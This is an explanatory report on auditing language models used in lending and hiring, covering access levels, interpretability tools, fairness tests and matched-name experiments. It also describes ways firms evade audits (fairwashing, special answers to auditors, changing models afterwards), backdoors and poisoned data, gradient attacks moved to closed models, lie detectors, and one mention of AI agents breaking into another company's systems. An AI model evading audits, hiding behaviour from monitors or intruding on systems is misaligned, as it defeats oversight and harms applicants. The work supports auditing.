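# Interpretability of deployed language models for auditing, debugging and fairness in business use

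## Business uses of language models and the kinds of access an auditor can have

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that takes in text and produces text one fragment at a time. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such a program between input and output. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set in advance. Interpretability becomes relevant to auditing when a business uses a language model in decisions about people and somebody asks the business to account for those decisions.

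*Beyond the Black Box*, by two Barclays analysts (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), lists report writing, chatbots, compliance work and investment advice as uses of language models in finance. In 2024, 38% of US mortgage lenders used some form of AI, and 63% of those relied on products from outside vendors, according to figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) reports that lenders now use agents, which are models that work in repeated steps and can call external tools, to help shorten applications and handle routine servicing. Language models are still not the standard tool for scoring credit. They usually perform worse than established statistical models on tables of figures, as Bank of England researchers note in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026). They are attractive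 for handling free text, and several proposals combine them with statistical models.

A lender might use a language model to recommend decisions on loan applications. It gets the model from a provider, the company that builds the model and sells or releases it. The lender is the deployer, the business that uses the model on its own customers. For each application, the lender's software writes a prompt with the applicant's name, credit score, income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value) and some facts about the neighbourhood. The prompt asks for two lines, a format that Agarwal and colleagues use in their audit. The first line gives the decision, approve or deny, and the second gives the reasons for any denial, chosen from the nine standard codes that US lenders report: debt-to-income ratio, employment history, credit history,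 collateral, insufficient cash, unverifiable information, incomplete application, mortgage insurance denied, and "other". A loan officer sees the recommendation and usually follows it.

If the model recommends denial, the applicant wants to know what to change before applying again and whether the stated reason is the real one. An applicant can act on a reason like "insufficient cash" but not on "other".

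The lender's risk manager cares less about this one file than about the next ten thousand. The manager wants to know whether the recommendations favour one group over another and whether they will stay the same after the provider's next update. These concerns remain when the lender buys the model from a vendor. According to *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* (National Mortgage Professional, 2026), the AI governance rules at Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from US lenders, also cover systems run by vendors.

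If the model mistook a monthly income for an annual one, the engineer wants to know where the mistake arose and whether a repair will break something else.

An outside auditor needs evidence that does not depend on the lender's word. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, who work under contract for the firm, from third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, who do not and so have less say in what the firm provides.

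Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that research on model internals should name its audience, because a developer can change a model but a policymaker can only use a summary of how it behaves.

### How a model turns an application into a decision

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-12B-IT, the Google model at the centre of Tripathy and Buckmann's work, has 48. Each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "46%" can take in the words "debt-to-income ratio" just before it. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey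 of interpretability methods, write the process as a running sum, which in simplified form is

x_next = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x))

where x is the set of vectors entering the layer. Each layer adds its contribution to what earlier layers have left there. The numbers that a model computes in this way while it processes a text are its activations. They differ from its weights, the fixed numbers that come out of training and govern the computation for every text alike.

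Each position can draw only on the positions before it. The last position in the prompt is therefore the place where the name, the income and the credit score have all had a chance to arrive, and it is where the answer comes from. The model turns the vector there into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tripathy and Buckmann block all tokens except A for approval and B for denial, and define the decision margin as

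M = score(A) − score(B)

A positive margin means approval. If the scores were 4.1 and 2.9, for example, the margin would be 1.2, which gives a 77% probability of approval when A and B are the only options. An applicant with a margin of 0.1 would get the same letter, so anyone who sees only the letter cannot tell the two cases apart.

For longer answers, the model appends each token it picks to the text and repeats the procedure, so the order of the output matters. In the lender's two-line format, the decision comes before the reason codes, so the codes cannot have influenced it. Written reasoning (also known as chain of thought) is step-by-step text that the model produces before its answer. This reasoning may influence the answer, because the answer token can draw on every token of it.

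### Who can see what

An auditor's access can stop at any of several points along this process. The table sets out four kinds.

| Access | What the holder can do with the lender's model | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit applications, read the decision and reason codes | Deployer; outside auditors, often with nothing more |
| Written reasoning and answer scores | Read the steps before the answer; see the margin as well as the letter | Provider; deployer and auditors where the provider's interface returns them |
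| Weights and activations | Record, analyse and change the computation itself | Provider; anyone who runs an open-weight model |
| Documents and training data | Study how people built, tested and set up the system | Provider for training data; deployer for its own prompts, logs and loan files |

The first row is an output-only, or black-box, audit, and the third is internal, or white-box, access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, arrange the first three rows as a cumulative scale that starts with the model's answer, adds the scores, and then adds hidden layers one by one from the output end inward. They treat the number of queries an auditor can make and the computing capacity of the auditor's own method as separate resources, since someone with full access but only twenty test cases may still learn little. The fourth row, which Casper, Kolt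 and colleagues (2024) call "outside-the-box" access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, is not on that scale, because an auditor can have many documents but no way to run the model.

Papers differ on what "grey-box" access, the middle of the range, includes. Casper and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the inner workings, such as token probabilities or some activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for logs, system prompts and retrieved documents, with no view of the model's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, place raw written reasoning under black-box access and answer scores under grey. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes the auditors of pymetrics' software for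 screening job candidates as having had "grey-box" access, but a reader cannot work out from that label alone what they could look at. It is therefore safer to list what auditors could see.

In the lender's case, probably no single party has all the evidence an auditor might need. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar case, in which a financial advisory firm buys an assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs with its prompts and retrieved documents, but cannot inspect the model's internals. The provider can inspect them and check whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who arrives afterwards has the inputs and outputs, and needs someone's cooperation to get anything more. They add that real cases are messier, since an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the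 system prompt.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. Charnock and colleagues, writing about tests for dangerous capabilities, report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Access can be limited even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the main model involved.

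Firms restrict access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data, and even answer scores can help an outsider reconstruct details of a model's architecture. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analysis they like through an interface but cannot copy the weights. Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur regard output access as the minimum because it leaves proprietary code closed, works on any kind of model, and lets auditors try hypothetical cases before release. They accept that some audits need more, while Casper and colleagues hold that output access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

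The model a lender chooses largely determines what access it can give an auditor. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need weights and activations, which in practice restricts outsiders to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has this internal access and can grant it to an auditor, but a lender that rents a closed model cannot.

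### Tools for looking inside

Real activations contain thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to explain the main tools. In this example, the model's activation for an application at some late layer is a pair (a, b), where a rises with the applicant's ability to repay and b depends on the applicant's name. One application has the activation (3, 1). An otherwise identical application, with a name that suggests a different race, has (3, −1).

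A **direction** is a line in the space of activations along which some concept varies. Here the two applications differ by (0, 2), so the second axis is the name direction. With a real model the researcher cannot read the axis off so easily and has to average. Tripathy and Buckmann take N pairs of applications that differ only in a racially associated name, subtract one activation from the other within each pair at a given layer, and compute the mean difference

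μ = (1/N) Σ (h_Black − h_White)

where h is the activation at the last token. Whatever varies haphazardly from pair to pair tends to cancel, and what the change of name does consistently remains.

A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains to recover one piece of information from a model's activations. Training the probe does not change the model. For the lender's model, the researcher would record activations for, say, a thousand applications, label each with the group that the applicant's name suggests, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. In the two-number example, a probe that classifies by the sign of b is correct both times.

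**Steering** means adding a direction to the activations during a run, to see whether the output changes. Tripathy and Buckmann's version replaces h with

h + d·α·μ

where α sets the strength and d is +1 or −1, to push towards one group's average or the other's. If an approval turns into a denial, the later layers respond to that direction.

All three tools need a researcher who already knows what to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) starts from the other end. In the account that Zhang and colleagues give, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that expands an activation into a much longer list of features, typically 16 to 128 times as long, and then rebuilds the original from that list. Its training penalises two things, errors in the rebuilt activation and the total amount of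 feature activity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here x is the activation, x̂ the rebuilt version, f the list of features, and λ the weight on keeping that list sparse. As a result, only a few features are active for any one text. In Tatsat and Shater's example, a question about the capital of France activates features related to the French flag, the Eiffel Tower and wine. The features come without names, so another language model usually processes the passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label such as "references to London". An SAE label is therefore a guess about one part of an approximation. The rebuilt activation never matches the original exactly, and small errors can accumulate in later layers.

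**Written reasoning** is the only item on the list that an auditor can read without special tools. Suppose the lender's model writes "the debt-to-income ratio of 46% is too high for this loan" and then recommends denial. That explanation may seem reasonable to a loan officer, but it is faithful only if the ratio in fact produced the decision. An auditor can check this by lowering the ratio to 30% and running the application again. If the model still recommends denial, and now writes that the employment history is too short, the first explanation was at best incomplete.

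### Encoded is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to make the decision. Much of the argument over internal audits depends on this difference.

Suppose that, for the earlier pair (a, b), the remaining computation gives the margin M = a − 2. Both applicants then get a margin of 1 and are approved. The probe still identifies the name group without error because the name is still encoded in b. Steering along the name direction has no effect at any strength, because the remaining computation does not use b.

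A language model can carry an applicant's name through its layers even when the name does not affect the output. The model is a general tool, and the same prompt could have ended with a request for a letter to the applicant, which would need the name. A later layer may also cancel what an earlier one has added, as Zhang and colleagues note, so a strong signal halfway through the model can have no effect at the end.

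Now let the margin be M = a + 0.2b − 2. The first applicant's margin is 1.2 and the second's is 0.8. Both are still approved, so a test that records only decisions shows no difference between them. For a weaker pair with a = 2, the margins are 0.2 and −0.2, and only one applicant gets the loan. The model uses the name for both pairs, but the name changes the decision only for applicants close to the threshold. An auditor who can see scores would notice its effect even with the first pair.

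Steering can also overstate the effect of a name. In this second version, starting from the first applicant and steering towards the other name with strength α gives a margin of M = 1.2 − 0.4α. At strength 1, steering reproduces the real difference between the two names, and the approval stands. At strength 5, the margin is −0.8 and the approval becomes a denial, although actually changing this applicant's name could not have caused a denial. Tripathy and Buckmann use strengths from 5 to 40 times the mean difference. A reversal at such strengths is good evidence that the later layers are sensitive to the direction, but weaker evidence about how names affect ordinary applications.

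Researchers can use gentler interventions to test for cause. In patching, they copy an activation from one run into another, for example from the second application into the first at a single layer, and measure how much the margin changes. In ablation, they set a component to zero or to its average. Zhang and colleagues consider such tests stronger evidence of cause than probes, but warn that the intervention can create artefacts and that the computation required grows with every component tested. Researchers commonly use probes to find candidate layers, then intervene only on those.

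### What counts as fair

Three ideas of fairness matter for the lender, and they can give different verdicts on the same model.

Equal approval rates are the simplest to measure. The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the model's average output for two groups:

gap = |average of f(x) in group 1 − average of f(x) in group 0|

where f(x) is 1 for approval and 0 for denial, or else the predicted probability. If the lender approves 70 of 100 applicants in one group and 55 of 100 in another, the gap is 15 percentage points. Gaps of this kind long predate language models. Agarwal and colleagues cite official figures for 2023 in which US lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional first-lien home purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. The gap by itself is silent about causes, since the applicants in the two groups may also differ in income,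 debt or savings.

Testing for equal treatment of matched applicants avoids that difficulty. The auditor submits two applications that are identical except for one attribute, so any difference in the output must come from that attribute. Each pair has four possible results: both approved, both denied, only the first denied, or only the second denied. Over many pairs, the counts of the last two results show whether the model favors one group. If 40 pairs go against the first group and 38 against the second, the model may just be inconsistent near the approval threshold. If the counts are 70 and 8, the model favors the second group.

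A model can pass either test and fail the other. If the lender's model applies one income threshold to everybody, every matched pair gets the same answer, but the group with lower incomes gets fewer approvals. The model could instead favour men on large loans and women on small ones, by amounts that balance. Approval rates would then be equal, but matched applicants would still get different answers because of their sex.

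US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral produces unequal results. Matched applications bear mostly on the first and approval rates on the second. The effect of an applicant's neighbourhood is harder to classify. Agarwal and colleagues never mention race in their prompts. They keep the applicant's finances fixed and swap a neighbourhood with many minority residents for a mostly White one in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. If the recommendation changes, the neighbourhood fields caused the change, but the model might be using them as a clue to either the applicant's race or property values, and the recommendation would look the same in both cases.

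## Theoretical limits of checking outputs alone

The doubt about the neighbourhood fields is one instance of a general argument that Casper and colleagues made in 2024 against relying on outputs alone. They mostly had general-purpose models in mind, but the steps of their argument also apply to a lender.

### The 2024 argument and the replies since

A model usually has too many possible inputs to test them all. Suppose the lender's prompt contained only five numbers, with 550 possible credit scores, 200 income bands, 500 loan amounts, 60 debt ratios and 100 loan-to-value ratios. There would be 330 billion different applications, and running them all at a thousand a second would take about ten years. Names, neighbourhoods and free text multiply the total. Auditors therefore pick inputs that seem relevant, and they are likely to miss failures that ordinary test sets do not trigger, such as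 a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase or pattern sets off.

The system an auditor tests is often a model combined with filters on its inputs and outputs. If a lender's filter removes every reply that mentions race, the auditor sees a well-behaved system but learns little about the underlying model. This matters once the lender changes the filter or uses the same model elsewhere without one.

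Results can also mislead because they depend on who wrote the questions. Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. A developer who knows the test can adjust the answers on the test cases without fixing the flaw. Output tests are also not much help with repairs, because the main remedy available from them is further training on the examples the system failed, which may not address the cause.

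With access to a model's weights and activations, an auditor can compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in an input or an internal value would change the output. Gradients could guide a search for an application where changing the name reverses the decision. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't be changed by a small amount, but workable approximations exist. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running gradient searches on open models and trying the results on the closed ones. An auditor with the weights can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it briefly on new examples, to see whether abilities that the provider suppressed come back. Training data can show where a bias came from, and an auditor can see from the provider's own test results which tests nobody has run yet.

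The paper concedes that some attacks that need only outputs are competitive, and that people writing prompts by hand produce some of the best ones. It also concedes that interpretability methods are imperfect and that nobody knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly. Its argument therefore shows that more access permits more kinds of test, but not that every audit needs those tests. The paper concludes only that auditors should say what access they had and that closer scrutiny calls for more access.

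*Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that the need for internal access will grow as output tests reach their limits, but in January 2026 developers still decided who got that access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), however, argues that output-only techniques become more desirable as companies disclose less. It adds that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss, so even the people with the deepest technical access do not see everything a system does.

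Goyal and colleagues gave the most direct reply in November 2026, when they measured how much more queries and more access to the model each help an auditor. For their fairness test, they trained 1,650 small classifiers with differing approval gaps between two groups, then trained auditing networks to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. For all but the smallest auditing networks, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. More access cut it by 1 to 3 points. The gap is calculated from outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. The classifiers had five inputs each and were very different from a language model, but this reasoning does not depend on size. An auditor who wants to estimate the lender's approval gap should ask to run more applications through the model before asking for its activations.

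### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 applications at random and finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run over n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A system that handles a million conversations could fail in 1,000 of them and still be consistent with the test results. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean tests. A bound of 0.1% may be good enough if the failures are clumsy sentences, which are only a nuisance, but a thousand unlawful denials could lead to a class action.

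This bound assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditor made the 3,000 applications by putting 100 names into each of 30 templates, and failures depend on the template, the test is closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000, and the bound is about 10%.

A larger difficulty is that the bound applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the tests. Suppose the model misreads the income of seasonal workers and wrongly denies one in five of them. If the test set contains three seasonal workers, there is a 0.8³, or 51%, chance that the model wrongly denies none of them and the test misses the problem. If the lender then opens a branch in a farming region where seasonal workers are 5% of applicants, their wrongful denials alone would make up 1% of all decisions there, or 10,000 in a million, ten times what the bound seemed to allow.

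An auditor can allow for the difference between the test population and the customers only by knowing how large it is. If no type of applicant is more than c times as common among customers as in the test population, the failure rate among customers is at most c times the rate in the test population, and the bound becomes 3c/n. Seasonal workers made up 0.1% of the test population but make up 5% of customers, so c is 50 and the bound is 5%. If the test population left out a type of applicant altogether, c is infinite and the test gives no bound. The bound also doesn't apply to the model after the provider's next update.

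### Systems that can tell an auditor from a customer

The discussion so far assumes that the system answers the auditor as it would answer anyone else, but it may not. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters report that Japanese regulators were using Meta's public library of advertisements to look for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches itself and deleted what came up, which cost less than checking advertisers systematically.

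They also work out how little lying a fairness audit requires. If the true gap is d, the rule tolerates a gap of ε, and the smaller group in the audit has n_min members, the firm must change at least

m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up. Take the earlier example of a 15-point gap between two groups of 100, and let the rule tolerate 5 points. Ten altered answers out of 200 are enough. The paper's own example is more striking, with two altered answers out of 400 hiding a one-point gap, but it proves less, since in a sample of that size chance alone moves the measured gap by about five points.

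Suppose a firm changes m of its n answers, and the auditor already knows the true answers to k of the questions, but the firm cannot tell which. The chance of catching at least one lie is then 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ. With 20 such questions, the auditor catches a firm that changed 10 of 200 answers about 64% of the time, and a firm that changed 2 of 400 about 10% of the time.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with a single audit interface and no other source of information cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The proof assumes that the firm knows both the audit questions and the fairness measure. Passing such an audit shows only that the audit interface meets the threshold, and customers may be using a different system.

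An auditor's background knowledge helps only if the firm doesn't know it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers an auditor who has in mind the sets of answers that an honest system might plausibly give. If the firm knows these sets, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, because the paper assumes that at least one of the sets is fair. A public benchmark is therefore poor protection, but a private file of labelled cases limits how much unfairness the firm can hide. The setup is a deliberate worst case, in which the firm recognises every audit question and receives them all at once.

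A firm can also tell the truth during the audit and change the model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, allow any such change as long as the new model repeats the old answers on the questions already asked. The auditor knows what family of models the firm uses, but not which member. If that family is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the range of approval gaps open to the firm after the audit is

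2 − (share of group 1 tested + share of group 0 tested)

Before any test, the signed gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Testing a tenth of all possible applicants in each group reduces the range only to 1.8. It makes no difference which applicants the auditor picks, so no selection method beats random sampling. In experiments on three tabular datasets, very simple models left the firm a narrow range on the larger datasets, while flexible tree-based models left it nearly the full range on two of the three. A large language model is presumably flexible too, although the theorem concerns yes-or-no classifiers over a finite list of inputs.

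All of these results assume that the firm wants to deceive the auditor. Many lenders do not, and a lender auditing a model it has bought has good reason to want true answers. The results also assume that the firm can recognize the audit, which the remedies try to prevent. In the 2026 protocol, the firm labels many more cases than the audit needs. The auditor then retrieves a hidden subset by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without the owner learning which ones. To be sure of passing, the firm has to falsify many more answers, which makes deception easier to detect. The protocol doesn't require access to the model's internals, but a regulator must be able to impose it.

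Explanations are open to similar abuse. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and blames their shoes. They assume yes-or-no decisions and inputs that divide cleanly into legitimate and forbidden ones. The customer cannot see the model but can check that the explanation fits their file and result. The service decides using the forbidden inputs, then finds a rule that uses only legitimate inputs and gives this customer the same answer, and explains that rule instead. Such rules are plentiful because half of all possible rules give any particular customer the required answer, so a single explanation can never expose the service.

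A lender might turn down a 62-year-old because of age but cite insufficient cash. The applicant has $8,000 in savings, and a rule requiring at least $9,000 would also have produced a denial. If the lender approves a 45-year-old with an otherwise identical file, the stated reason must be false. Every service that uses forbidden inputs has at least one such pair, but only a search of all possible inputs is sure to find it.

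That is the worst case, and ordinary cases are easier. The same paper reports a trial with 30 small neural networks and a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers. Replacing four sensitive features with those of another customer changed the decision 4.25% of the time, and replacing only sex and status changed it 0.27% of the time. The paper calculates that 99% confidence of finding a telltale pair requires 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second. The formula used above for clean tests gives somewhat fewer, about 110 and 1,700. Either number is feasible unless the service blocks people who ask too often. With a language model, one pair would not be conclusive, because the model may answer the same file differently on two runs. The proof also depends heavily on which inputs are classed as legitimate and which as forbidden. If neighbourhood counts as legitimate, a model that relies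 on it would pass, however closely neighbourhood tracks race.

### Counterfactuals, outcomes and simpler models

Several writers doubt that the inside of the model is the right place to look. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) start from an applicant's need to understand a decision, contest it, and know what to change. A counterfactual explanation serves all three needs. In their example, a lender rejects an applicant with a recorded income of £30,000 but would have approved the loan at £45,000. If the applicant actually earned £48,000, they now know which figure to dispute. The model's mechanism would be no use to them, since even the small network that the paper builds as an illustration has 941 weights.

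To find a counterfactual, the lender keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, and y′ is the score the applicant wants. The sum adds up how far each feature k has moved relative to its usual spread, the median absolute deviation MAD_k. The lender raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. Measuring distance this way tends to change only one or two features, so the explanation can be given in one sentence.

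A counterfactual explanation is easier to test than a bare reason for a decision, because it implies what the decision on a second application should be. If a lender tells a rejected applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and the applicant reapplies with that income and nothing else changed, the lender has to approve the loan or admit that the explanation was wrong. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could promise by contract to honour the terms for a fixed period.

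"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" illustrates its method with a neural network that predicts law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. The counterfactuals for Black students changed the student's race, which exposed the network's dependence on it, but those for white students left race alone. A counterfactual that does not mention race is therefore no evidence that race was irrelevant. The paper recommends large-scale statistics for detecting systematic bias and expresses doubt that explanations of individual decisions can help much. It also warns that in complex data such as images, the search can produce an unrealistic input, which is probably true of free text as well. The case for counterfactuals is strong for an applicant who has received a decision, but it hardly addresses the auditor's problem.

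Some legal scholars say that auditors should look at results. *Discriminating Credit Algorithms* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2020) argues that with machine learning it may be impossible to determine which inputs drive a disparity, and that there is no reliable way to detect when an innocent-looking input stands in for race. It concludes that fair lending law should therefore focus on outcomes. On this view, activations that show no sign of bias would not help a lender whose approvals are badly skewed.

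*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) compares how much a lender earns on loans to different groups, using about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lender. If loans to one group earn more, the lender is probably charging that group more than its risk justifies. Because the measure uses real loans, there is no concern that test cases differ from actual customers or that the model behaves differently when audited. However, the figures are available only after borrowers have repaid or defaulted, which is too late for a lender that is still choosing a model. Only the lender has these figures, and they don't show how the people it refused would have repaid.

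The claim that nobody can detect proxies for race predates most methods for reading concepts inside language models. Experiments are needed to determine whether these methods are reliable enough to overturn it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of an opaque model cannot be perfectly faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. Even perfect agreement on outputs would not show that the two reach them for the same reasons. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin answers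 that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the simple model could have relied on race even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. This is an argument against output-only audits, but the same objection applies to sparse autoencoders, which are also approximations.

The alternative is a model that people can read. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors as input. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version would require firms to report how well an interpretable model does on the same task, so they would at least have to try one.

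The proposal is strong for loan scoring. Rudin's claim that simple models match complex ones applies especially to tables of meaningful figures, which language models handle poorly. A lender that feeds five numbers to a language model gives up transparency and probably accuracy. The case is weaker when the input is text, such as a letter explaining a gap in employment. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from records that included free-text repair tickets, and the most accurate models were again sparse ones with meaningful features. But someone has to turn the text into features, and if a language model does this, that step has the same audit problem.

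### Whether internal access closes the gap

No finite number of output tests can certify a system on every input unless the auditor can assume something about how it behaves on the inputs not tested. For example, if a credit rule can only become more favourable as income rises, one approval at £45,000 shows that it would also approve anyone with a higher income and an otherwise identical file. The kind of model Rudin advocates can be built to have this property. A language model comes with no such guarantee, so each test shows only how the model handles that input.

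Access to the weights does not easily provide the guarantee that output checks lack. The weights determine the model's response to every input, but a developer who tests a local copy by trial faces the same exhaustive search as customers who query the model remotely, as Le Merrer and Trédan point out. Casper and colleagues hope that researchers can understand a model's mechanism well enough to predict its behaviour across whole classes of input, but the thorough studies they cite concern simple tasks. They also suggest that if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence that the model does not flatter users according to their politics. The lender's auditor will rarely get such a result, because a name in the prompt tends to remain detectable in the activations.

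The experiments by Goyal and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether access to a model's internals helps auditors. In one, a dishonest developer reported a small classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Detectors given only the yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, however many queries they had. Adding the raw score and the hidden layers raised this to about 0.69 on average, a real improvement but still mediocre. In another experiment, detectors were trained to recognise when four open-weight language models were lying on instruction. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on kinds absent from their training data. For one of the unfamiliar kinds, detectors given hidden layers did slightly worse than detectors given only the text and a summary of the answer scores.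 Internal tools can evidently have a coverage problem too, missing unfamiliar kinds of lie much as output tests can miss kinds of applicant.

The model an auditor inspects may also differ from the one the firm uses. A firm willing to give auditors special answers could also give them special weights. Many layers of activations are harder to fake than a single yes or no, but only deployment records can connect the weights the auditor examined to the decision an applicant received.

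## Experiments that compare decisions on matched applications

The matched-application test comes from field studies of discrimination by human employers. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with typically White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports both figures and applies the same method to language models.

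An auditor can send a model the same résumé twice under different names, because the model normally retains nothing from one query to the next. Field experimenters cannot easily do this with recruiters, who would become suspicious of the duplicate.

### Counting the flips

Suppose the lender's auditor runs 1,000 pairs that differ only in the name. In 45 pairs only the applicant with a name from the first group gets approval, in 25 only the other applicant does, and the remaining 930 pairs receive the same decision twice. The gap in approval rates is

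(45 − 25) / 1,000 = 2 percentage points

If names had no systematic effect, each of the 70 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from even. With b flips in one direction and c in the other,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (45 − 25)² / 70 = 5.7

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). Gao and colleagues subtract 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it. This correction for small counts lowers the result here to 5.2 and barely changes p.

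The same gap is much weaker evidence when flips are common. With 245 flips one way and 225 the other, the gap is still 2 points, but χ² falls to 0.9 and p rises to 0.36. When a model flips this often, the auditor should run some applications twice, unchanged, to see how many flips occur anyway.

### Which group the models favour

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models from eight providers. They took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone screen. The table shows five of the models, and a positive gap means the model favoured White-associated names.

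| Model and release date | Callback rate | Only the White-named candidate called back | Only the Black-named candidate called back | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
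| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by slightly more than the human employers had. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin and four showed no clear gap. With 14 tests at the 5% level, there is about a 51% chance of at least one false positive even if no model is biased. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0036, and seven of the nine results remain significant at that level. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, including Claude 3 Haiku by 5.8 points.

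Even when the gap in callback rates between groups is near zero, a model can treat many matched candidates differently. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two candidates in 2,803 pairs, about 12% of the total. Because it called back so few people, over 40% of the White-named candidates it selected had a Black-named twin whom it rejected, and the share was nearly the same in reverse. The model always picked its most probable word, so random sampling cannot explain these differences. Any change of name might affect its answer, regardless of race. Testing pairs with two names from the same group would show whether race plays a role.

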